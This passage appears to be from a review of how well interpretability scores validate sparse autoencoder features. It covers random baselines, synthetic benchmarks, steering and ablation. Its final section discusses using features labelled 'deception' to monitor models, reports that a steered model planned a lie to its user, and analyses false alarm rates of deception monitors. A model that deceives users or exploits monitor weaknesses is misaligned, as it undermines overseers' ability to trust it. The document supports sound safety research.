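Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they randomised the other weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A third version was the model before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated.

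They trained an SAE on each version and computed fuzzing scores for 100 features per SAE, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

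Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models the spread was usually lower and didn't increase in this way, and many features seem to have responded to only one or a few tokens.

A feature that fires only on the word "lion" is monosemantic and easy to explain, even if the network it came from has learned nothing. Its high explanation score is therefore correct, but the score does not show that the SAE found something the model learned.

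The mathematics gives a reason to expect such features. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of concept directions with a little noise, $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon,$$

which is again a sum of directions with the same sparse strengths $z$. A random layer of this kind moves the concepts to new directions without mixing up which inputs contain them. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, but when Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, the output was still easy to describe with a few active features. In some cases it was easier than the input had been.

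Language may be unusual in this respect, because many of its concepts correspond to particular words and each word is rare. Heap and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so it can't be identified from any single input token.

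### Image features compared with human labels

The SAEs tested by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, were for the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They used one set of bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and one set of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They then computed several scores for trained SAEs, for an untrained SAE and for random activations, with these results for CLIP:

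| Score | What it measures | Separated trained from untrained and random? |
|---|---|---|
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Hardly, on either dataset |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | How well features predict labelled attributes | Only on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same neighbours after encoding | No; the untrained SAE scored highest |
| MATCHScore | Overlap between features and labels | Yes |
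| TAPAScore | Response when one attribute of an image changes | Yes |

Klotz and colleagues designed the last two, MATCHScore and TAPAScore. For MATCHScore, they found up to three features for each attribute that together fire on the images with that label, then computed F1 and averaged it over the attributes. For TAPAScore, they used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a striped belly instead of a plain one, or a street scene with and without a car. The matched features should switch on when their attribute appears and off when it disappears. TAPAScore was near zero for untrained and random features.

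Random activations are a good negative case because they are unrelated to the image content. A unit that fires on random images should have an MS equal to the average similarity between images in the dataset. If trained SAEs score barely higher than that, either most of their features responded to very mixed images or the general resemblance between images hid the differences. The second explanation is plausible for the bird photographs, since every image shows a bird. Klotz and colleagues also averaged MS over all features, and they acknowledge that it was not designed for this. The result is evidence against using average MS to judge a whole SAE, but MS may still identify the best features within one.

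MATCHScore had an advantage in this comparison because it uses the labels directly. It also rises with the number of features even for untrained SAEs, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score when they compare SAEs of different sizes. A match by three features together doesn't show that any one of them is monosemantic, although the version of the score that allows only one feature also passed. A perfectly monosemantic feature doesn't raise the score if nobody labelled its concept.

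TAPAScore can reveal matches that depend on something other than the attribute. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, MATCHScore rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries may have contained features that tracked the background or the species. But the edited images are imperfect. In a blind check, people rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter. For the everyday scenes, they inspected every pair they kept.

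### Are the scores at fault, or the SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues blame the evaluation methods and say explicitly that their paper is not a verdict against SAEs. Heap and colleagues also don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. But some of the evidence counts against SAEs. After 5% of its training, one ordinary SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training. They suspect that the encoder mainly learns to choose well from a nearly random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed it.

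Groups of SAE features might represent concepts together even if single features don't. Korznikov and colleagues argue that features meaningful only in groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs, because researchers label and steer features one at a time. They add that when a probe could use five features, the best baseline was only 3% to 8% less accurate than the trained SAE. This gap was larger than with one feature in five of the six settings, a modest sign that training helps groups of features represent concepts.

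Random features of real activations may also not be a true negative case, which would mean that neither the scores nor the SAEs are at fault. Texts on the same topic tend to have similar activations, so the few texts furthest along a random direction may share a topic. A feature that fires only on those texts could be fairly monosemantic by accident. The best frozen decoder also depended on the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations. A high score for a random feature is a mistake only if the feature responds to unrelated things, and none of these studies established that independently of the scores.

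Explanation scores did reasonably well in tests where the answer is clearer. They fell to near chance in Heap and colleagues' control, and they also fell for random encoders. The random baselines therefore don't show that explanation scores are insensitive to monosemanticity, but they do show that a high average score isn't enough to conclude, as people often do, that an SAE has found the concepts a model learned to use.

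A firmer test of monosemanticity scores would use units built to be polysemantic. A researcher could add the activations of a feature for koalas to those of a feature for ice hockey. The merged unit must be less monosemantic than either original, whatever one thinks of SAEs. Its MS should be lower, but its explanation score might not be if the explainer names both concepts.

### Artificial data with known features

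A researcher who creates artificial activations chooses the true features and can compare them with what an SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave their SAEs 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so a perfect solution was available.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a similarity above 0.8, while the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some true features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained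 variance therefore did not indicate which SAE had found the right features.

The setting was a harsh one. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each has a neighbour with a similarity of roughly 0.35, so interference is severe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and milder model, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions and an average nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.15. An activation is

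$$\mathbf a=\sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384}c_i\,\mathbf d_i+\mathbf b,$$

where $\mathbf d_i$ is the direction of true feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (usually zero) and $\mathbf b$ is a constant. About 34 true features are active at once. Their frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution like that of words in a language, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of them belong to 128 family trees, in which "dog" can be active only if "animal" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't both be active.

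The recommended SAE for this data has only 4,096 features, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure its quality in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each SAE direction $\mathbf w_j$ with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over them:

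$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{4{,}096}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\mathbf w_j\cdot\mathbf d_i\right|.$$

The other measure compares when features fire. It treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best, then averages the detectors' F1 scores. This average comes closer to measuring monosemanticity than MCC does, because it falls when a feature fires outside its concept or misses instances of it. MCC compares only directions, and a feature with a nearly perfect direction can still fire at the wrong times.

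Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether an SAE had recovered the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but did poorly on both measures of recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true directions overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better and recovered the true features worse. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, had the best F1, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Classifiers trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common true features. This shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect those features, so at least some of the errors came from the SAEs.

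Even when the true features are known, the ranking of SAEs can depend on how one measures recovery. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same artificial data and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features worst of four types. They took the best match for each true feature, whereas MCC requires one-to-one pairs. Their training settings may also have differed.

### How the standard benchmarks did

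*SAEBench* (2025) is the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin audited six of its scores. Two are versions of sparse probing, one with 5 datasets and a newer one, called sae-probes, with 113. Two others are an average explanation score and RAVEL. The remaining two involve switching features off:

- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. For example, all the doctors in its training data might be men, so it can use gender to recognise doctors. The researcher switches off the $N$ features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
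- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which compares the damage to one class with the damage to others, here uses professions as the classes and switches off the $N$ most relevant features.

Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for the artificial model. A probing task might be to detect whether true feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two true features is active. He then trained 35 SAEs, of five types at seven levels of sparsity, and calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark score and each truth measure. With 35 SAEs, each correlation has a standard error of very roughly 0.15.

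| Benchmark | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 SAE features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing of combined concepts, 16 SAE features | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

(The probes in the first two rows look for single true features that are common enough for the SAE to have learned. The combined concepts in the third row each include a rarer one.)

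Chanin counts a benchmark as successful if it tracks either truth measure, and so considers sparse probing reasonably well calibrated. But the F1 column matters more for monosemanticity, and even sparse probing did much worse there, probably because a probe can have its own threshold and so isn't penalised when a feature also fires weakly where it shouldn't. Sparse probing also had trouble distinguishing between SAEs at the top of the scale. With 16 features, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single true features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

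TPP failed in a different way. Chanin included groups of rare true features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn, and expected scores on these groups to be unrelated to SAE quality. But TPP scores on them correlated with MCC at 0.42 to 0.75, which was higher than the correlations for the true features that the SAEs should have learned.

SCR failed most clearly. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 most common true features, with exactly the right activations, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at the standard setting of $N=10$. This ranking is clearly wrong because the dictionary was perfect by construction. SCR may have failed because a perfect dictionary needs only one feature for a simple attribute, so switching off ten also removes nine that represent something else.

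### Training, noise and similar SAEs

Chanin also scored SAEs over the course of training on Gemma-2-2B, assuming that a good score should improve. With $N=500$, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on. At the standard setting, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. The correct result is less certain here than in the perfect dictionary test, because reconstruction can improve while features become less monosemantic. But sparse probing, RAVEL and the explanation score all rose, so the test is still further evidence against SCR and TPP.

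To measure noise, he scored a single SAE five times with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold was 0.008 for sae-probes with five features and 0.016 for the explanation score. For TPP with $N=50$ it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

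A score with low noise of this kind may still fail to tell SAEs apart. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, changing one setting between versions. Only 7 of 34 scores varied more between versions than expected by chance, and the explanation score was not one of the seven. Four of the seven measured reconstruction.

The scores also agreed with each other more when the SAEs differed more. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four SAEs with large differences in type and sparsity, but 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Probing with one feature and probing with ten ranked the similar SAEs in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. Two random rankings of four items disagree at least that much 38% of the time, so this result could easily be chance. The average of 0.08 is stronger evidence of disagreement because it covers many pairs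 of scores, but the similar SAEs may also have been about equally good, in which case there was no correct order to agree on. Either way, a better score on one benchmark is very weak evidence that a small design change improved an SAE.

### How much the artificial data can show

Chanin couldn't test explanation scores or RAVEL on the artificial data, because explanation scores require text that a judge can read and RAVEL requires a language model whose answers can change. Intruder detection has the same problem, and MS would need images. The scores that come closest to measuring monosemanticity therefore lack this kind of ground truth, and the shuffled and random SAEs are a much cruder substitute.

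Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the artificial model reproduces several findings from SAEs trained on real language models. Matryoshka SAEs have better features than their reconstruction suggests, and SAE features detect concepts less well than classifiers trained with labels. SAEs with more active features catch more instances of a concept but also produce more false alarms.

It is simpler than a language model in other ways. Every true feature is a single direction by design, so the data can't include concepts with a more complicated geometry. SAEs assume the same thing, which makes the test easier for them but perhaps unrepresentative for scores. Each activation is also drawn independently, with no surrounding context.

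The results also depend on how the model is set up. In variants with different firing rates or more variable strengths, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though some of that range is noise because each variant used only five trained SAEs. Sparse probing's correlation was steadier on the more active variants but was zero when true features fired half as often. Researchers can't tell which variant is the most realistic because they don't know how many concepts a real model represents or how often those concepts occur together.

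## Whether a high score predicts what a unit does in the model

Most monosemanticity scores describe when a unit is active, but many researchers use them to choose units that will change the model's output in a particular way. So far their predictive validity for that purpose looks weak, although this is partly due to how researchers measure effects.

### Ablation and steering

To find out what a feature does, researchers change its activation and run the rest of the model. Suppose the model's activation vector at some token is $h$, and the feature has activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$. Ablation sets the feature to zero, which removes its contribution:

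$$h'=h-a\,d.$$

Steering usually adds more of the direction:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,m\,d,$$

where $m$ is typically the feature's highest activation in a sample of text and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on some set of inputs, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in some context.

These formulas edit the original vector. If a researcher edits the SAE's reconstruction instead, reconstruction error also changes the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edited reconstruction with an unedited one.

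Ablation and steering can both mislead. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that ablating one feature understates its role if other features carry the same information. Steering can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces, so a large effect may be weak evidence of what the feature normally does.

Researchers who move from a feature's inputs to its role in the model are making an inference like this:

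1. The feature is active on inputs about X and on almost nothing else.
2. If a feature is active only on inputs about X, the model's later layers use it for something to do with X.
3. Therefore, the model uses the feature for something to do with X.

A high score supports only the first premise, and people often leave the second unstated. A little calculus shows how the second can fail. Let $y$ be some output of the model, such as the logit of the word "koala", and let $g$ be the gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$. For a small contribution, ablating the feature changes $y$ by about

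$$\Delta y\approx -a\,(d\cdot g).$$

An explanation score depends on the activation $a$ but not on the decoder direction $d$ or the gradient $g$, as Chanin's test with shuffled decoder directions confirmed. If later layers don't respond to $d$, then $d\cdot g$ is zero and ablating the feature has no effect, even if it identifies koalas accurately. The gradient also varies with context, so one feature can have different effects at different tokens.

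### Do SAEs with better explanation scores steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are more useful for steering. They used 90 SAEs, covering three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had about 16,000 features. For each one, they computed an average explanation score and then steered the model with 100 features that had written descriptions.

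The steering test came from AxBench, a benchmark in which the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept. A language-model judge rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: how well it brings in the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the steering score 0. Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

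Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's $\tau$ between the explanation and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In other words, the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. To check whether design choices explained this, they repeated the comparison among SAEs of the same type, SAEs with the same sparsity and SAEs for the same language model. They also repeated everything after selecting features for steering:

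| SAEs compared | $\tau$ before selection | $\tau$ after selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Same type (average) | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Same sparsity (average) | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Same language model (average) | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Each comparison holds only one choice fixed, so the 18 SAEs of one type, for example, still differ in sparsity and language model. The drop to 0.17 at fixed sparsity, with a confidence interval that includes zero, suggests that sparsity accounts for some of the overall association. The association also varied with the level of sparsity, with $\tau$ at 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520.

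The steering test may make the association look stronger than it is. The concept the model has to bring in comes from the feature's written description, so a bad description could lower both scores. But random error in the steering scores would make the association look weaker.

To select features, Wang and colleagues amplified each one and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed. They kept the features that changed it most, in either direction. This more than doubled the average steering score for all three models, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B. $\tau$ then fell to 0.08, so they conclude that interpretability and steering diverge most among the most effective features.

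The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because it sets a steering score recomputed for the selected features against an explanation score for the whole SAE. The selected features could be much easier or harder to explain than the rest. The result does show that an SAE's average explanation score poorly predicts how well its best features steer. To find out whether better-explained features within an SAE also steer better, a researcher would have to correlate the two scores across individual features.

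### Steering one concept and leaving the others alone

A feature can change many concepts besides the intended one. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested for this with about 383,000 artificial sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). One example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." The researchers could also control how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, appeared together.

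They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and computed four standard scores:

- Disentanglement is high if each feature carries information about only one concept.
- Completeness is high if the information about each concept is concentrated in one feature.
- Informativeness is high if the features together predict the concepts accurately.
- Explicitness is high if a simple predictor is enough to do this.

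The SAEs scored well on every measure except completeness. Most features carried information about one concept, but a probe for a concept needed at least ten features before it stopped improving noticeably. From these scores alone, a researcher could reasonably expect steering a feature to change one concept and not the other three.

For the steering test, Mueller and colleagues set a feature to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. Their selectivity score is

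$$\frac{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_j|},$$

where each $\Delta$ is a change in log-probability and $j$ runs over the values of the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training data they report, and 0.62 in the other. At 0.3, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. The sum covers several values, so a typical single side effect was still smaller than the intended one. Some features were much more selective, with a best score of 2.74.

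Side effects were common even when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the SAE's training data, and raising the correlation to 0.9 made little difference. The effect of steering two features together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. Mueller and colleagues take this to mean that the features act on separate parts of activation space but still influence shared outputs.

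This is good evidence that high disentanglement scores don't guarantee selective steering. It is less direct evidence about individual features, because Mueller and colleagues chose each feature to steer by its estimated effect on the output, and a different feature could have had the best detection score for the concept. Steering at five times the maximum may also have added side effects that the feature doesn't have at ordinary strengths. Some side effects may also come from associations in the language model itself. If the model has learned that news tends to be negative, even a perfect feature for news could make the output more negative.

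### Where researchers measure the effect

The measured effect of ablating a feature also depends on the token where researchers ablate it. A feature may be active at hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually choose the one where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this choice depends on the SAE, so researchers may test nearly the same feature at different tokens in two SAEs. Among six SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, any two gave the same token for only 30% to 48% of their matched features.

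To isolate the effect of the token, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different settings, such as learning rate and sparsity, but the same starting weights, so that each feature began with the same direction in all six. The tokens selected for a given feature in two of the SAEs matched 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% if each had been picked at random from the tokens where the feature was active.

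Noël then measured how much ablation changed the model's predictions. When each SAE used its own preferred tokens, disagreement between SAEs about particular features made up 7.6% of the variance in these effects. That share fell to about zero when all six SAEs used the same tokens. On Gemma-3-1B, using shared tokens reduced it from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under another rule for choosing them. In an earlier version of the paper, Noël had concluded that causal importance wasn't a property of the feature at all, but withdrew that conclusion after making this comparison.

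Differences between tokens for the same feature accounted for 67.4% of the variance, which limits what any monosemanticity score could predict. If a researcher ablates each feature at one randomly chosen token where it is active, at most about 33% of the variance reflects differences between features. By the attenuation formula, even a perfect predictor of a feature's average effect could correlate with the measurements at no more than about $\sqrt{0.33}\approx0.57$. Averaging over ten tokens would raise the limit to about 0.91.

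The effect of ablating a feature also depends on how much the ablation changes the activation vector. Ablation subtracts $a\,d$, so the change is bigger when the feature is more active. Noël compared a dictionary's rarest features with features from a random dictionary that fired about equally often. The rare features had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change to the activation vector. Both differences were statistically significant, so which group appears to have the larger effect depends on the measure.

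Noël also checked five published papers that ablate single features. Only one, by Templeton and colleagues, specified the token, which was a hand-picked example. The experiments on the effect of shared tokens were limited to two small Gemma models, SAEs with relatively little training, and features that were active at the same tokens in all six SAEs.

### Scoring the input and output sides separately

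Since what activates a feature and what the feature causes can differ, one can describe and score them separately. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that does this in three parts:

- For the input score, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature according to its description, and similar prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates.
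- For the output score, the agent amplifies the feature and observes which tokens become more or less likely. The description gains credit for covering the promoted tokens and loses credit if it also fits suppressed ones.
- For the functional score, a judge rates from 1 to 5 how well an explanation connects the two sides.

Two researchers independently rated the functional explanations of 40 features without seeing the scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the functional score. This is a useful check on the judge, though both raters had worked on interpreting SAEs, and they did not rate the input and output descriptions separately.

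Liu and colleagues then compared what each feature responded to with what it promoted, for 215 features that had passed both the input and output tests. The two meanings were the same for 29.3% of the features, including one that responded to construction materials and promoted words such as "mortar" and "limestone". They were different but connected for 63.7%, including a tourism feature that promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7.0% had no clear connection between the two meanings. One of these features responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

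The features in the 70.7% aren't necessarily defective. A language model predicts what comes next, so a feature that recognises tourism should often promote a place name instead of another word for tourism. The distinction between "the same" and "connected" also depends on judgment. Liu and colleagues count a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "amended" as having two different meanings, but another judge might not. The result mainly shows that a description of a feature's inputs often doesn't fully describe its effects, which fits the low correlation that Li and colleagues found between input and output readability.

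Information about effects also helped in choosing features for steering. On 500 AxBench concepts, selecting features with the agent's descriptions and scores raised a summary measure of steering performance by 23% compared with no selection. A simpler filter that used only each feature's effect on output tokens did slightly worse than no selection.

### Cases where activation does predict effect

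A feature's inputs sometimes predict its effects well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports experiments on camera images edited to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians. Among the features that responded most to an edit, those that became more active also tended to increase braking when amplified. This may be an unusually easy case, because a driving model has few outputs and driving well requires it to connect red lights with braking.

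Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found something similar in language. They used a version of F1 to match SAE features for Gemma-2-9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Their full selection procedure also required that amplifying a feature affect the output, but dropping this requirement reduced steering performance only modestly. Features they selected by activation alone still steered better than random ones, even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. F1 penalises features for missing instances of a concept, which may make it a better predictor of steering than an explanation score. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 matches from each forum and favoured common tags, so their result is weak evidence about ordinary features.

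The prediction failed badly for a less concrete property, the correctness of a model's answers. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tested 300 SAE features chosen partly because their activations correlated with correctness. Ablating a single feature changed the model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, by only 0.0125 percentage points on average. Steering with 50 to 300 of the features together didn't improve accuracy or calibration either, which makes redundancy between features a less likely explanation for the small effect.

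### Probes and prompts as competitors

A feature that clearly represents one concept should help detect that concept or make it appear in the model's output. Researchers can test this by comparing SAE features with simpler methods for the same tasks.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page. They trained sparse probes on up to 128 SAE features each. They then tested whether adding these probes to five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the model's original activations, improved performance when they used whichever method did best on validation data for each task.

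Under ordinary conditions, this rule chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. They also had no advantage over logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

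This result is from early 2025, but results from newer SAEs haven't clearly overturned it. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) describes a new type of SAE that beat earlier ones on SAEBench's probing tasks but did only marginally better than them on the 113 datasets.

The evidence on steering is more mixed. In the AxBench results released in early 2025, simple methods beat SAE features, and prompting worked best. Jørgensen and Hansen showed in May 2026 that SAE features could do much better when they were selected more carefully and each had its own steering strength. Their features came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, but didn't fully match prompting.

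Two methods that do not use SAE features have since beaten prompting on the same benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained steering vectors to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to a model's activations, and their best versions compared favourably with prompting. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, used small trained changes to the model's attention layers. Their method scored 1.51 out of 2 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.52 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.05 and 1.24 for prompting. The features that Wang and colleagues selected scored only 0.33 and 0.29 on these models, although the concepts and procedures differed.

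SAEs have done better at controlling how a model reasons. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that SAE steering beat a prompt-based method in most cases and ordinary steering vectors by 15% on average. SAE features may be more useful when the desired behaviour is hard to produce with a prompt.

A feature can lose these comparisons and still be monosemantic. A probe trained on labels can fit the exact boundary of a task, whereas an SAE feature may have one clear meaning that differs slightly from the label. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting also has an advantage because developers train models to follow prompts. A successful intervention doesn't guarantee that the SAE learned the right feature either. In one setting, the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues edited facts about as well as fully trained ones.

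### Does weak prediction count against the scores?

A defender of the scores could reply that monosemanticity was never supposed to imply causal usefulness. The single-concept, similarity and matching definitions all concern a unit's inputs. By those definitions, a feature that responds only to tourism is monosemantic whether it promotes "tourist", "Malibu" or nothing. A high score for that feature is therefore correct, and a researcher who expected good steering made a bad inference from it. This fits Cronbach and Meehl's view that one validates an inference and not a test. Wang and colleagues take a similar position on their own results. They still expect written descriptions of features to be valuable, for example for filtering data, but think explanation scores alone are not enough for choosing an SAE.

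The reply doesn't help a researcher who uses the single-role definition, because that definition concerns a unit's effects. Under it, if the scores predict those effects poorly, that is evidence against the scores' validity.

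## What the evidence means for safety claims

Researchers who find a feature in a language model and label it "deception" might conclude that the model has a concept of deception, that they will notice when it lies, or that it isn't lying now. These conclusions need different kinds of evidence, and a high monosemanticity score provides only some of it. The table sorts claims based on labelled features into five types and lists what has to be true for each. Coverage means that the feature responds to every instance of the concept.

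| Claim | Premise | What the premise needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the model represents deception | The feature is active on deception and on little else | Reliability, and tests on similar topics |
| | The model learned this, and the SAE didn't just pick up on particular words | Comparison with randomised models |
| Monitoring: the feature fires when the model deceives | The feature fires in most cases where the model deceives | Coverage |
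| | It seldom fires in the rest of the model's ordinary use | Reliability, and a measured false alarm rate |
| Intervention: suppressing the feature removes the deception | The model deceives less when someone suppresses the feature | Causal evidence |
| | Suppressing a random feature equally strongly doesn't do the same | Causal evidence |
| | The model doesn't go on deceiving by means of other features | Causal evidence and coverage |
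| Absence: no deception feature is active, so the model isn't deceiving | The dictionary has features for every kind of deception in question | Complete dictionary, at least for deception |
| | The researchers know which features these are | Reliability |
| | At least one of them fires whenever the model deceives | Coverage |
| Enumeration: we have listed everything relevant | The dictionary has a feature for every relevant concept | Complete dictionary |
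| | The labels are good enough for a search to find all of these features | Reliability |
| | The part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct contains nothing relevant | Complete dictionary |

Monosemanticity scores mostly concern whether a feature is active on one thing and little else. They are therefore relevant to presence claims and to half of a monitoring claim, but provide little evidence for most of the other premises.

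### Presence

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, flattery, backdoors in code and biological weapons. They supported the labels with steering experiments as well as examples. In one experiment, they set a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, and the model used its scratchpad to plan a lie to the user. But they warned against inferring much from the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They wrote that many of the features could plausibly be useful for safety, but that their results didn't show that any were.

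Presence claims are easy to overinterpret. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model about itself, with questions such as "How do you feel?", one of the most active features represented AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity. They point out that this doesn't imply malicious goals, since the model might use the feature when explaining that it is trained to be harmless. The model was presumably trained on many stories about killer robots, so it would be more surprising if it had no such feature.

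Presence claims are the easiest of the five to support, but they are the least useful for predicting what a model will do. Safety researchers usually want to know whether a model represents its own deception, but a feature that fires on novels about liars shows only that the model represents deception as a topic.

### Monitoring and the base rate

Suppose a feature fires on 90% of deceptive responses and 1% of other responses. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 99%, or 94.5%, which sounds excellent. But suppose also that only 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive. In a million responses, the numbers would be:

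| | Feature fires | Feature doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are correct, or about 8%. In general, if $h$ is the share of deceptive responses on which the feature fires, $f$ the share of other responses on which it fires, and $b$ the share of all responses that are deceptive, the share of correct alarms is

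$$\frac{hb}{hb+f(1-b)}.$$

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate $f$ would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Even if the feature never fired on harmless responses, a researcher would need to test about 3,300 of them to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.09%. An explanation score based on 20 passages uses far too little data to establish this.

A feature can still be useful if only 8% of the responses it flags are deceptive. A reviewer would read about 12 flagged responses for each deceptive one found, rather than 1,000 chosen at random. The feature therefore helps reviewers choose what to read, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular response is deceptive.

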